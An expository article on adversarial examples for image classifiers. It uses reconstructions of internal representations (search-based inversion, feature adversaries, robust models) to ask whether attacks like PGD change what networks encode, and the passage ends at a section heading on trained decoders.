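# Do adversarial examples change what a neural network perceives? Evidence from reconstructions of its internal representations

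## The question and the terms it needs

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "panda" or "school bus". An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually slightly, to make a model give a wrong output. A person comparing the altered picture with the original typically sees no difference. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported the effect in deep networks and named it. The paper shows ordinary photographs beside almost identical copies, and AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, labelled every copy an ostrich.

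The best-known adversarial example is a photograph of a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed each of its pixel values by 0.007, roughly the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet, a classifier built at Google, had labelled the original correctly. It labelled the altered copy a gibbon with high confidence, as Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues note in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019).

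This error could arise in two ways. The network may compute an internal description that still fits a panda and go wrong only in the last step, from description to label. Or the small change to the pixels may grow on its way through the network until the internal description fits a gibbon, so that the last step correctly labels a description that is already wrong. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes the choice as one between a network with flawed decision boundaries and a network that "sees" another class. Both would produce the label "gibbon", so telling them apart requires examining the internal description, most directly by turning it back into a picture.

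Here, what a network "perceives" means what it encodes, which is whatever someone could recover about the picture from the numbers inside the network (its activations). The word implies nothing about experience. A network also may not use everything it encodes. *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (2026) warns that a network's decision need not depend on a pattern that researchers can read out of it, so a panda that someone can recover from the activations may play no part in the choice of label.

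### From pixels to a label

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers. The first layer of the network computes many weighted sums of these numbers and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The results, called the layer's activations, are the input to the next layer. The representation of an image $x$ at a given layer is the full list of activations that the network computes for it at that layer. In ResNet-50, a 50-layer network used in several of the decoding experiments, the representation just before the last layer has 2,048 numbers.

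The last layer is the classification head. It turns the final representation $h$ into one score per class, the logits:

$$z = Wh + b$$

ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs used in most of this research, has 1,000 classes, so a classifier trained on it produces 1,000 logits. Its chosen label is the class with the largest logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities, and a classifier's "confidence" is the probability it gives its chosen label.

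Because the head is linear, the two readings have a simple geometry. Let $w_i$ and $w_j$ be the rows of $W$ that belong to the classes "panda" and "gibbon". The head prefers panda as long as

$$(w_i - w_j)\cdot h + (b_i - b_j) > 0,$$

and the points where this expression equals zero form a flat boundary through the space of representations. An attack that flips the label has pushed $h$ across the boundary. It may have done so with a short step, because $h$ lay close to the boundary in the first place, and then the representation still has mostly panda photographs for neighbours. Or it may have carried $h$ a long way, into the region where the representations of gibbon photographs lie. The head returns the same label in both cases.

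The choice of layer also matters. Teterwak and colleagues decode the logits, which come one step after the final representation. The label depends only on which logit is largest, so after an attack changes the label, the other 999 logits can in principle still carry a lot of information about the original picture.

### How an attack finds its perturbation

Write $y$ for the true label of an image $x$ and $\hat y(x)$ for the label that the network returns. A perturbation $\delta$, the change added to the image, makes $x+\delta$ a successful adversarial example of size at most $\epsilon$ if

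$$\hat y(x+\delta) \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon .$$

The norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value. Some papers use the Euclidean length of $\delta$ instead. Papers also differ in the scale they use for $\epsilon$. An $\epsilon$ of 16 with pixel values from 0 to 255 is about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Usage is looser than this formula. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, notes that the field has no standard definition. He prefers to define an adversarial example as an input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake, whether or not it succeeds, with no requirement that the perturbation be small. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, add that "mistake" does not mean disagreement with people, since adversarial examples for people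 would then be impossible. In practice they count an output as wrong if it differs from the label people gave the unaltered image, assuming that a small perturbation does not change the true class. The comparison between label and representation needs the same assumption, because if the attacker had replaced the panda in the image with a gibbon, the label "gibbon" would be correct.

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that yields a chosen label $l$:

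$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad\text{such that}\quad f(x+r)=l \ \text{ and } \ x+r\in[0,1]^m .$$

An exact solution is impractical for a deep network, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of $r$ and the network's loss for the label $l$, and adjusted the weight until the label flipped. The loss, which training reduces, is high when the network gives that label a low probability. Their results on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, show that the direction of a change matters much more than its size. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Perturbations of about 0.06, optimised against particular networks, reduced those networks' accuracy to zero.

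The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, is the cheap attack that Goodfellow and colleagues used on the panda. It takes a single step:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The gradient gives the direction in which changing each pixel value raises the loss for the true label. FGSM moves every pixel value by exactly $\epsilon$ in that direction. It needs one backward pass through the network.

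The success of so crude a step fits the explanation in the same paper. Consider a weighted sum $w\cdot x$ with $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$. If each input moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by $\epsilon m n$. With 150,528 inputs, an average weight magnitude of 0.01 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.007, the sum grows by more than 10, although no input has changed visibly. The arithmetic holds for any weighted sum with many inputs, whether in the head or in an earlier layer, so it doesn't show where in the network the damage arises. Researchers in computer vision often treat distance between representations as a stand-in for visual similarity. Goodfellow and colleagues call this resemblance flawed if two pictures that look identical belong to completely different classes in the network's representation. The "if" is fair, since the error rates and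 confidences they report don't show whether this happens.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, replaces the single step with many small ones:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big).$$

The attack recomputes the gradient at each new point $x^t$ and takes a step of size $\alpha$. If a pixel value has moved more than $\epsilon$ from its original, the projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ sets it back to the limit. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, used this scheme with steps of one grey level out of 255 and took 20 steps when $\epsilon$ was 16. They kept $\epsilon$ at or below 16 in their later experiments because people see such perturbations as slight noise, if they notice them at all. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial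 Attacks*, restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses, so they conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients will do much better than PGD.

FGSM and PGD differ enough that a result for one need not hold for the other. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports an ImageNet error rate of 63 to 69% under FGSM, for $\epsilon$ from 2 to 32 grey levels, and more than 99% under a many-step attack. Kurakin and colleagues found that raising $\epsilon$ to make up for FGSM's weakness eventually destroys the content of the picture, even for people. A poor reconstruction after an FGSM attack with a large $\epsilon$ may therefore reflect damage that anyone can see in the input.

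The formulas for FGSM and PGD describe untargeted attacks, which push the network away from the true label and accept whatever label comes next. On ImageNet that is often a close relative. Kurakin and colleagues complain of "uninteresting" errors in which the network mistakes one breed of sled dog for another. A targeted attack fixes the wrong label $t$ in advance and steps in the direction that lowers the loss for $t$:

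$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(x^{k} - \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{k},t)\big)\Big).$$

Their least-likely-class attack sets $t$ to the label to which the network gives the lowest probability for the original image, so that a dog becomes, for example, an airplane. This choice matters for decoding experiments because viewers could easily tell a dog from an airplane in a blurry reconstruction, while few could tell one breed of sled dog from another.

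### Robust models and self-supervised encoders

Adversarial training means putting adversarial examples into the training set with their correct labels. In the version of Goodfellow and colleagues, half of the training loss came from the original images and half from FGSM copies, which the procedure regenerated as the network changed. On MNIST the error rate of one type of network on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues stated the aim as a problem with two levels:

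$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization trains the weights against the worst perturbation the attack finds. A network trained this way is called a robust model, and one trained only on ordinary images is called a standard model. Robust models still make errors under attack. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues' best network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, was 46% accurate against PGD.

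Robust networks may also make a different kind of error. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026), fooling a robust ResNet-50 seemed to require perturbations with more recognisable content than fooling a standard one. For example, boats that the robust network classified as cars had acquired parts that look like wheels. If the altered picture contains traces of a car, a car in the reconstruction is less surprising.

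Networks also differ in their training signal. The encoder is the part of a network that produces the representation. A supervised encoder learns by predicting labels, so its training does not reward keeping details that do not help separate the classes. A self-supervised encoder learns from images without labels. In the most successful recent methods, it learns to give similar representations to differently cropped or recoloured versions of the same photograph. To turn it into a classifier, researchers then train a head on labelled images. If they leave the encoder unchanged, the labels influence only the head, not the representation. Such classifiers can still be attacked. Szegedy and colleagues trained a car detector on top of a large network that had learned from unlabelled YouTube images, and small perturbations made the detector miss the cars.

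### Turning a representation back into a picture

A reconstruction is an image that a method produces from a representation alone, without access to the input. *Readout Representation* (2025) gives a compact statement of the task. For an encoder $f$ and a target representation $h$, find the inputs whose representations come closest to $h$:

$$\pi(h) = \arg\min_{x} \mathcal{L}\big(f(x),h\big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures the mismatch, for vision models the squared distance. Inversion by search attacks this problem head-on, by gradient descent on the pixels of a trial image. The alternative is to train a separate network, a decoder, on many pairs of representations and images, after which it maps any new representation to a picture in one pass or a few.

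*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) points out that search has almost the same form as the attacks, so on a non-robust encoder it ends in images that nobody can interpret. Decoders, by contrast, have learned from natural images and tend to return natural-looking ones.

Neither method can be expected to give a unique answer, because encoders discard information and many different images have nearly the same representation. Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021) use this ambiguity in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*. Their decoder generates several images from one representation, and they treat whatever stays the same across the images as encoded and whatever varies as discarded.

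### Three possible results

Suppose that someone passes the altered panda through GoogLeNet, takes the final representation and decodes it.

If the reconstruction still shows a panda, the representation encodes the original object, and the head causes the error because its decision boundary is too close to that representation. A different head on the same encoder might label this image correctly, and any other program that uses the representation, such as a search for similar photographs, might work as before.

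If the reconstruction shows a gibbon, the label fits what the network encodes, and the error arose in the layers before the head. A new head would not help much, because it would receive a representation similar to that of a gibbon photograph.

Or the reconstruction may show neither animal, only a blur or a jumble of parts. This would suggest a representation unlike that of any natural image. The head would still return a label, because every point in the space lies on one side or the other of each boundary. Some theories of adversarial examples give reason to expect this result. Wiyatno and colleagues describe one explanation in which the perturbation pushes the input off the set of natural images. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) similarly claims that the decision boundary runs very close to the natural images, so an attack crosses it by taking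 a tiny step out of their set. On this account, the attack produces a "pseudo-image" rather than a true member of the other class.

A reconstruction could show a mixture, such as an animal with the panda's pose and the gibbon's fur, and the answer may change with the layer or with $\epsilon$. *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (2026) describes adversarial methods as computing small perturbations that cause large changes in a network's "internal representation or output". Whether a given attack changes both has to be measured.

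A toy example shows that a flipped label and a nearly unchanged representation can go together. Let a representation have 100 coordinates, 99 of them equal to 1 and the last equal to 0.2. The head uses only the sign of the last coordinate: positive means panda, negative means gibbon. An attack changes 0.2 to −0.2, and the label flips. The cosine similarity between the old and the new representation, which is 1 for two lists of numbers that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles, is

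$$\frac{99\cdot 1 + 0.2\cdot(-0.2)}{99 + 0.2^2} = \frac{98.96}{99.04} \approx 0.999 .$$

A decoder whose pictures vary gradually with all the coordinates would return almost the same picture of a panda. If the attack also changes 50 of the other coordinates from 1 to −1, the cosine similarity drops to about −0.01. The decoder then receives a very different vector, but the head still returns "gibbon".

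The word "gradually" matters because a decoder's output could also change abruptly with a single coordinate. Suppose that in all the photographs the decoder learned from, a negative last coordinate went together with gibbons. The decoder may then have learned to draw a gibbon whenever that coordinate is negative. If so, it would draw one here, even though the other 99 coordinates are unchanged from the panda photograph.

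## Reconstruction by searching for a matching image

Unlike a decoder, inversion by search adds no associations learned from training photographs. Anything visible in the result must come from the target representation, the starting image or the rule that keeps the pixels plausible. Most disputes about the method are about which of these three is responsible for what appears in the image.

### The search, step by step

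Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, developed the version that researchers later applied to attacked images. Let $\Phi(x)$ be the representation of a trial image $x$ at the chosen layer and $\Phi_0$ the target. The search looks for

$$x^* = \arg\min_{x}\ \frac{\|\Phi(x)-\Phi_0\|^2}{\|\Phi_0\|^2} + \lambda\,\mathcal{R}(x).$$

The first term is the mismatch between the two representations. The second is a penalty on images that do not look natural, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. One part of the penalty discourages extreme pixel values. The other part, total variation, adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels:

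$$\mathcal{R}_V(x) = \sum_{i,j}\Big[(x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j})^2 + (x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j})^2\Big].$$

The search includes a penalty because a classifier can discard a lot of fine detail, so minimizing the mismatch alone doesn't determine that detail. The total variation penalty fills it in with smooth patches.

The search begins with random noise. At each step, the encoder computes the representation of the trial image, a backward pass computes the gradient of the objective with respect to every pixel value, and the search changes the pixels slightly to reduce the objective. Mahendran and Vedaldi combined each gradient with a running average of the earlier ones. After a few hundred steps, they cut the step size to a tenth and continued until the image settled.

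Many images share nearly the same representation, so the starting image influences which of them the search reaches. Mahendran and Vedaldi therefore ran several searches for the same photograph from different starting images. For a photograph of a flamingo, reconstructions from the deepest layers showed several flamingos, or parts of them, at different positions and scales. Those layers had kept the bird's appearance but little about its place in the picture. Starting from noise also ensures that information about the original photograph can reach the result only through the representation.

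Their test network was a close copy of AlexNet, and they inverted each of its layers for 100 ImageNet photographs. They gave the remaining mismatch as a percentage of the average distance between the representations of two different photographs, because a raw distance is large or small only relative to how far apart representations usually lie. With the settings they preferred, the mismatch rarely exceeded 20%. Inverting the convolutional layers produced a photographically faithful picture that became fuzzier with depth. Inverting the fully connected layers near the end, which have 4,096 numbers each, produced a composition of parts similar but not identical to those in the photograph.

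When Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted the logits, making the penalty a hundred times weaker lowered the average mismatch from 8.5% to 5.3%. But with a very weak penalty, the search produced images that matched accurately and barely resembled anything natural. They therefore chose the penalty's weight, $\lambda$, for each layer partly by looking at the pictures, reasoning that the method should produce images that make visual sense. That is reasonable for their purpose, but it means that a recognisable result partly reflects the choice of $\lambda$.

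### Inversions of attacked images

Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu (2019), in *FDA*, used this search to test whether an adversarial example's representation retains usable information about the clean image. They inverted successive layers of VGG-16, a 16-layer ImageNet classifier, once for a photograph and once for a copy that PGD had pushed towards the least likely label. The two sets of reconstructions were very similar. The same happened at Mixed_7b, a block near the end of Inception-V3, a later Google network. In both networks, the search recovered the original object from the representation of an image that the network had mislabelled. The main text shows only one photograph per network, so these pictures are weak evidence of how often this happens.

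The comparison that makes these pictures informative is with a different attack. Ganeshan and colleagues argue that PGD spares the representation because its objective concerns only the output. Their own Feature Disruptive Attack, or FDA, ignores the output and works on the activations after every nonlinearity. At each position in a layer it takes the mean activation over the channels of the clean image. Activations above this mean probably support the current prediction, so the attack lowers them, and it raises the others:

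$$\max_{\tilde x}\ \sum_i\Big[\log\big\|\{a_i(\tilde x): a_i(x)<C_i\}\big\|_2-\log\big\|\{a_i(\tilde x): a_i(x)>C_i\}\big\|_2\Big]\quad\text{such that}\quad \|\tilde x-x\|_\infty<\epsilon .$$

$a_i$ is the activations of layer $i$, and $C_i$ is their mean at each position. The formula does not use a label. After this attack, the search on Mixed_7b no longer recovered the original object, and in VGG-16 the object disappeared from the inversions of the later layers.

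Ganeshan and colleagues also measured how far FDA and three variants of PGD move the final representation, which they call the pre-logits. Every attack had an $\epsilon$ of 8 grey levels and took 10 steps of one level, and the distances are averages over 1,000 images. The "most likely" variant of PGD lowers the probability of the label the network currently predicts. The "margin" variant pushes some other logit above the logit of that label. The "least likely" variant is the least-likely-class attack of Kurakin and colleagues. Cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity.

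| Attack | Cosine distance, ResNet-152 | Cosine distance, Inception-V3 | New label's old rank, Inception-V3 | Old label's new rank, Inception-V3 | Caption score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, most likely | 0.49 | 0.51 | 62 | 525 | 47.95 |
| PGD, margin | 0.37 | 0.41 | 22 | 64 | – |
| PGD, least likely | 0.60 | 0.49 | 599 | 92 | 47.13 |
| FDA | 0.81 | 0.55 | 550 | 669 | 4.90 |

The two rank measures use the network's ordering of the 1,000 classes by probability. The old label's new rank is the original label's position after the attack, and the new label's old rank is the winning label's position before it. Both are averages over the misclassified images in a set of 5,000, under weaker attacks with an $\epsilon$ of 4 and five steps. In a random order, a label's average rank would be about 500.

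After the least-likely attack, the winning label had ranked far down the list beforehand, but the original label still ranks about 92nd out of 1,000. After the most-likely attack, the original label drops to 525th, roughly the rank expected by chance, but the label that replaces it had ranked about 62nd and so was already fairly plausible. Ganeshan and colleagues take both patterns as signs that PGD leaves traces of the clean image, since FDA scores high on both measures at once. The argument is stronger for the least-likely attack. The most-likely attack is untargeted, and untargeted attacks often end in a related class anyway, while the logits it produces no longer favour the original label.

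Ganeshan and colleagues also tested the attacks without relying on the classification head, using Show-and-Tell, a captioning program whose encoder is Inception-V3. They computed the attacks on the ordinary ImageNet version of Inception-V3 and passed the altered images to the captioner. Without an attack, the captions' CIDEr score, which measures agreement with human-written captions, was 103.21. PGD roughly halved the score, and FDA cut it to 4.90, close to the 2.84 for pure white noise. The captioner could therefore still get some information from its encoder after PGD, but almost none after FDA.

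Halving the score is still a considerable loss, and it may understate the damage. The captioner's encoder had been trained for two million more steps, so it differed slightly from the network the attack targeted. When the attack had access to the captioner itself, the most-likely variant of PGD reduced the score from 94.90 to 31.70. Ganeshan and colleagues suggest that PGD may change the features so that they support a similar but different object. A caption that named the wrong animal but correctly placed it on a branch would keep part of its score.

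They also tried style transfer, which redraws one image in the style of another. The result kept the full structure of the scene when the photographs had been altered by PGD, but not when they had been altered by FDA. This agrees with the inversions but is not independent of them, because the style-transfer method they used also searches for an image whose activations match given ones.

### How a distance of 0.60 fits with a nearly unchanged picture

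A cosine distance of 0.60 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.40. The attack has therefore changed the representation a great deal compared with the toy panda, where the similarity was 0.999 and the picture was unchanged. The search still returned an image almost the same as the clean photograph.

The numbers and the pictures conflict partly because they come from different networks. The distance of 0.60 is for the final representation of ResNet-152, while the pictures come from VGG-16 and Inception-V3. For Inception-V3, the distances are 0.41 to 0.51 under PGD and 0.55 under FDA. But this raises another puzzle, because the pictures differ completely even though the distances are so close. The distance at the final representation is a poor indicator of whether the object reappears in the reconstruction.

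The layers also differ. Mixed_7b produces an 8 by 8 grid with 2,048 channels. After one more block, the network averages each channel over the grid to get the 2,048 numbers of the final representation. Suppose the 64 values of one channel average 0.5 and vary around that average by about 1. If the attack adds 0.5 at every position, the average doubles, but the pattern across positions, which carries the layout of the scene, stays the same. A search that matches the grid could therefore still reconstruct the original object, even though the averaged representation has moved far. This example shows only that such a result is possible, and nobody has shown that PGD works this way in Inception-V3.

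The 0.60 is also hard to interpret because Ganeshan and colleagues' table doesn't give the typical distance between two photographs, which Mahendran and Vedaldi divided their distances by. The final representation of ResNet-152 consists of averages of activations that are never negative, so cosine distances there can only lie between 0 and 1. If two unrelated photographs are typically 0.6 apart, PGD has moved the representation as far as switching to an unrelated photograph would, but if they are typically 0.9 apart, it has moved it less than that.

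A representation can also move a long way without much change in the reconstructed image. In *Readout Representation*, researchers added random noise to the representations of 64 ImageNet photographs, then searched for images that matched the noisy representations. In the lower and middle layers of VGG19, the reconstructions stayed within a correlation distance of 0.1 of the original photographs even when the noise had moved the representation by 0.7. (Correlation distance is cosine distance after subtracting each vector's mean.) The researchers found a similar tolerance in the lower and middle layers of DINOv2, a self-supervised encoder, but only in the lower layers of CLIP, an encoder trained to match images with captions.

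This is less surprising given the number of dimensions involved. The layer that the paper uses for its example pictures, conv3_1 in VGG19, has 802,816 activations for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, while the image itself has only 150,528 numbers. The representations of all possible images therefore fill only a thin part of the space, and a random displacement mostly points out of it, towards representations that no image has. The search can only return an image, so it settles on one whose representation is nearby, often the original. A final representation of 2,048 numbers largely lacks this protection.

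It is also missing for attacks. The representation of an adversarial example comes from an actual image, the altered photograph, so a search could match it perfectly. Tolerance to random noise shows that a distance of 0.60 need not destroy a picture, but a displacement chosen by an attack can still be harmful, as it was with FDA.

### Feature adversaries: the same search from another photograph

Replace the random noise at the start of the search with a photograph of a different object, forbid the pixels to move far, and the method of reconstruction becomes a method of attack. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, constructed feature adversaries in this way. They take a source image $I_s$, such as a car, and a guide image $I_g$, such as a dog, and solve

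$$I_\alpha = \arg\min_{I}\ \|\phi_k(I)-\phi_k(I_g)\|_2^2\quad\text{such that}\quad \|I-I_s\|_\infty<\delta ,$$

where $\phi_k$ gives the representation at layer $k$ and $\delta$ plays the part of $\epsilon$. The mismatch term is the one that Mahendran and Vedaldi use. A limit on the distance from the source has taken the place of the natural-image penalty.

Most of the experiments used CaffeNet, a near copy of AlexNet, and a $\delta$ of 10 grey levels out of 255, a change people hardly notice. The main target was FC7, the layer of 4,096 numbers just before the logits. Sabour and colleagues divided the remaining distance to the guide by the original distance between source and guide. At FC7 this ratio averaged 0.32 for a $\delta$ of 5, 0.12 for a $\delta$ of 10 and 0.05 for a $\delta$ of 25. The guide was much harder to imitate at Conv2, an early layer, where the ratio was 0.66 for a $\delta$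 of 10 and still 0.45 for a $\delta$ of 25.

The altered image's label usually changed along with its representation, even though the optimisation did not use labels. In 100 random pairs, CaffeNet never gave the altered image the source's label and gave it the guide's label in 95 cases. Other networks, including GoogLeNet, gave it the guide's label in 97 to 100% of cases. In 71% of pairs on CaffeNet, the three photographs nearest to the altered image at FC7 were also the three nearest to the guide.

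Sabour and colleagues then inverted these representations with Mahendran and Vedaldi's method. When they altered a source image to match the guide at FC7, the inversion from FC7 looked like the guide, and inversions from lower layers looked more like the source. When they altered the image to match the guide at C3, the third convolutional layer, the inversion from C3 looked like a mixture of the two. In almost all cases, the guide began to appear at the layer the attack targeted.

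These inversions serve as a control for the pictures in *FDA*. If an input looks like a car but its representation is close enough to that of a dog photograph, the search returns a dog. This shows that search with a smoothness penalty does not always return the object that a person sees in the input. So when the search returns the clean object after PGD, this is evidence that PGD has not replaced the representation in the way a feature adversary does.

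The comparison also shows that a reconstruction from a standard model depends on the starting image and the penalty used in the search, as well as on the representation. The altered car and the photograph of the dog have nearly the same representation at FC7. A search that starts from the car can end in a picture of a car, while one that starts from noise, with a penalty against rough textures, ends in something like the dog. These two results also have nearly the same representation at FC7.

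The effect also occurs in an untrained network. When Sabour and colleagues gave CaffeNet random weights with orthogonal rows, the ratio at FC7 for a $\delta$ of 10 was again 0.12. This network had not learned to perceive dogs, so closeness to the representation of a dog photograph is, by itself, weak evidence that a trained network perceives one. The attack often failed on handwritten digits and low-resolution images unless the perturbation was large enough for traces of the guide to become visible.

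Most attacks aim at a label, and Sabour and colleagues compared their images with adversarial examples of that kind, which they made by the method of Szegedy and colleagues. They counted how many active units the adversarial example and its source had in common, as a share of all units active in either:

| Layer of CaffeNet | Attack on the label | Feature adversary |
|---|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | 94% | 78% |
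| Third convolutional layer | 85% | 60% |
| Fifth convolutional layer | 70% | 33% |
| FC7 | 39% | 12% |

Under an attack on the label, the network still uses most of the same units as it does for the original image through the convolutional layers, and most of the overlap disappears only near the end. This fits Ganeshan and colleagues' finding of familiar pictures from convolutional layers but large distances at the final representation. The two results come from different networks and attacks, though. Szegedy and colleagues' attack looks for the smallest change that works, whereas PGD may push the image well past the decision boundary.

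Sabour and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to the photographs around each altered image's nearest neighbour at FC7. Feature adversaries fitted this model well, but images made by attacking the label did not. For the label attacks, the change at FC7 looks more like a move away from natural representations than into those of the new class.

### Robust models make the search informative

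Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, removed the natural-image penalty altogether and compared a standard with a robust ResNet-50. They started from one photograph and searched for an image with the final representation of another:

$$x_1' = x_1+\arg\min_{\delta}\ \|R(x_1+\delta)-R(x_2)\|_2 .$$

Here $R$ is the final representation, $x_1$ the starting photograph and $x_2$ the target. The search ran for 10,000 steps, with effectively no limit on how much it could change the pixels. Most of the results come from a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and insect, but the experiment produced similar pictures on the full 1,000 classes.

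With the standard network, the result often still looked like the starting photograph even though its representation was close to the target's, which made it an unintended feature adversary. With the robust network, the result resembled the target in its main features, whichever photograph the search started from. This was also true when the search started from noise, and when the target came from a class that the network had never been trained on.

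A second experiment explains much of the difference. Engstrom and colleagues limited how far the search could move from its starting photograph and measured how close it came to the target representation. With the standard network, the search came close within a small radius, but with the robust network it needed a radius far larger than the perturbations used in training, which had a Euclidean length of at most 3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. A perturbation of length 3, spread evenly over all the pixel values, changes each by about 2 grey levels.

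A simple bound states the idea. Suppose that a change of length $r$ in the pixels can move the representation by at most $Lr$. To reach a target representation at distance $D$, the search then needs a change of at least

$$r \ge \frac{D}{L}.$$

In a standard network $L$ is large, so the search can match the target's representation by adding a faint pattern across the picture, without drawing anything. Adversarial training makes the network less sensitive to such patterns, so the search has to make large changes. The bound does not explain why large changes should produce a recognisable dog instead of strong noise. The only evidence that they do is experimental, including the observation that traces of the target appeared in the robust network's results even when a tight limit on pixel changes prevented the representations from matching.

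Engstrom and colleagues use this result to argue that the earlier method, a search with a natural-image penalty, is not fully faithful to the model, because nobody can separate what the penalty contributed from what the representation contained. Their own method avoids the penalty, but it gives readable pictures only for robust networks, and most demonstrations of adversarial examples concern standard ones. The robust ResNet-50 was also less accurate, labelling 57.9% of unaltered photographs correctly on the full ImageNet, against 76.1% for the standard one.

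Later work found the same contrast between standard and robust networks. In *Interpretable Computer Vision Models through Adversarial Training*, Boychev (2023) repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 and 150 ImageNet classes, and used a separate network, Inception-V3, to compare the results. On the ImageNet classes, the average distance between original and inverted images was 23.3 for the standard model and 12.8 for the robust one. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that images matched to the middle or deeper layers of a single network tend to become unrecognisable, except in robust convolutional networks.

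Newer encoders behave in the same way. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, a search that started from a plain grey image gave only noise on a standard CLIP encoder. The researchers then trained the encoder further to reduce

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \|\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)-\phi(x+\delta)\|_2^2 ,$$

where $\phi_{\text{orig}}$ is the original encoder, $\phi$ the new one, and $\epsilon$ is 4 grey levels out of 255. This training acts on the representation directly, without any labels. Afterwards the same search produced pictures with the right content.

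Other methods also work better with robust networks. *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis* (2021) reports that trained decoders reconstruct photographs more faithfully from them. Teterwak and colleagues tested such a decoder on FGSM images. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) reports that people find images with matched representations easier to recognise when the network is robust.

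### What search can establish about a standard model

For an attacked panda, the altered photograph itself is always an exact solution to the matching problem. It shows a panda, so a search without a penalty that found it would "recover" the panda whatever the network had encoded. The natural-image penalty makes the search less likely to settle on this solution. Suppose an attack moves every pixel value up or down by 8 grey levels, independently of its neighbours. In a flat part of the picture, where total variation would otherwise be near zero, neighbouring values then differ by 0 half of the time and by 16 the other half. The squared differences average 128, and with two neighbours per pixel the penalty rises by 256 per pixel value. Real perturbations are less random than this, but a search with a strong penalty will still avoid them.

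The search therefore has to find a smoother image. A clean panda image matches the attacked representation imperfectly, and a gibbon image might match it better or worse. If a search that starts from noise produces the panda, the attacked representation must still contain enough information to specify one, since a preference for smooth patches cannot produce an animal on its own. Sabour and colleagues' inversions make it likely that another animal would have appeared if the attacked representation had come to resemble that of the other animal's photograph. The result is solid for the convolutional layers of VGG-16 and for Mixed_7b under PGD.

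A reconstruction that looks like a panda doesn't settle whether the representation also encodes something of the gibbon. A smooth image of a panda may omit the part of the representation that the attack changed. One could check this by passing the reconstruction through the network again. If the network labels it "gibbon", the reconstruction has kept what caused the error, and the later layers map a panda-like representation to the wrong label. If the network labels it "panda", the search has recovered the information that survived the attack but lost what caused the error. The main text of *FDA* reports neither these labels nor how closely its reconstructions match the target representations.

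A failed search is weaker evidence than a successful one. When no object appears, the representation may have lost the information, or it may still contain the information in a form that this search, with its particular penalty and starting point, can't recover. For FDA, the information is more likely to be lost, because the captioner, which uses the representation in an entirely different way, also did hardly better than on white noise. For a standard CLIP encoder, the search must be failing to recover information that is there, because it returns noise even for ordinary photographs, which the encoder represents well enough to classify.

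That failure also limits how far the older results extend to current encoders. The searches that inverted attacked images used CaffeNet in 2016 and VGG-16 and Inception-V3 in 2019. The 2025 experiments on CLIP and DINOv2 inverted ordinary photographs or representations with random noise, so they do not repeat the comparison between PGD and FDA. To repeat it on a standard CLIP encoder's final representation, researchers would need a stronger way to keep reconstructions natural than a penalty on rough textures, and a network trained on photographs is the obvious candidate.

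## Trained decoders applied to supervised classifiers

A decoder needs no hand-written penalty on rough textures, because it learns from photographs what images normally look like. Mahendran and Vedaldi mentioned earlier proposals to train a second network as the inverse of the first, but noted that an encoder usually has no unique inverse. In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) instead trained a network to return the average of all the natural images that could have produced a representation. The decoders that researchers later applied to attacked images build on theirs.

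### Learning from pairs of representation and image

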